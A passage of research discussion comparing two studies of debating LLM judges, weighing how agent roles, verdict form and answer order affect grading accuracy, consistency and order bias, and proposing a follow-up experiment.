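Song and colleagues found that two neutral judges could discuss a text with little loss of accuracy, whereas Ma and colleagues found lower consistency in every pairing they tested. The agents' assigned roles may explain much of this difference. Ma and colleagues' instructions encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, so their debates were more like those between the strict and lenient pairs than those between the neutral ones.

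Accuracy and consistency can also change separately. A judge that gives every essay a three is consistent but useless for ranking. A judge with a small average error may still change its verdict on close cases when the order of two answers is swapped. Song and colleagues had their judges grade one text at a time, so the experiment could not show whether discussion made the judges more sensitive to order.

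Several of Song and colleagues' panels kept lowering their marks over later rounds. In Ma and colleagues' debates, where agents chose between two answers, consistency stayed roughly flat after the first round. The form of the verdict may explain this difference, because a mark can fall a little each round, while a choice changes only when the other answer comes to seem better.

Running Ma and colleagues' comparisons with two neutral judges would help to separate these explanations, as long as researchers also reran each debate with the prompt unchanged. If changing the order still altered more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, and the difference was larger than for a single judge, that would mean discussion increases bias even between judges with equal roles.
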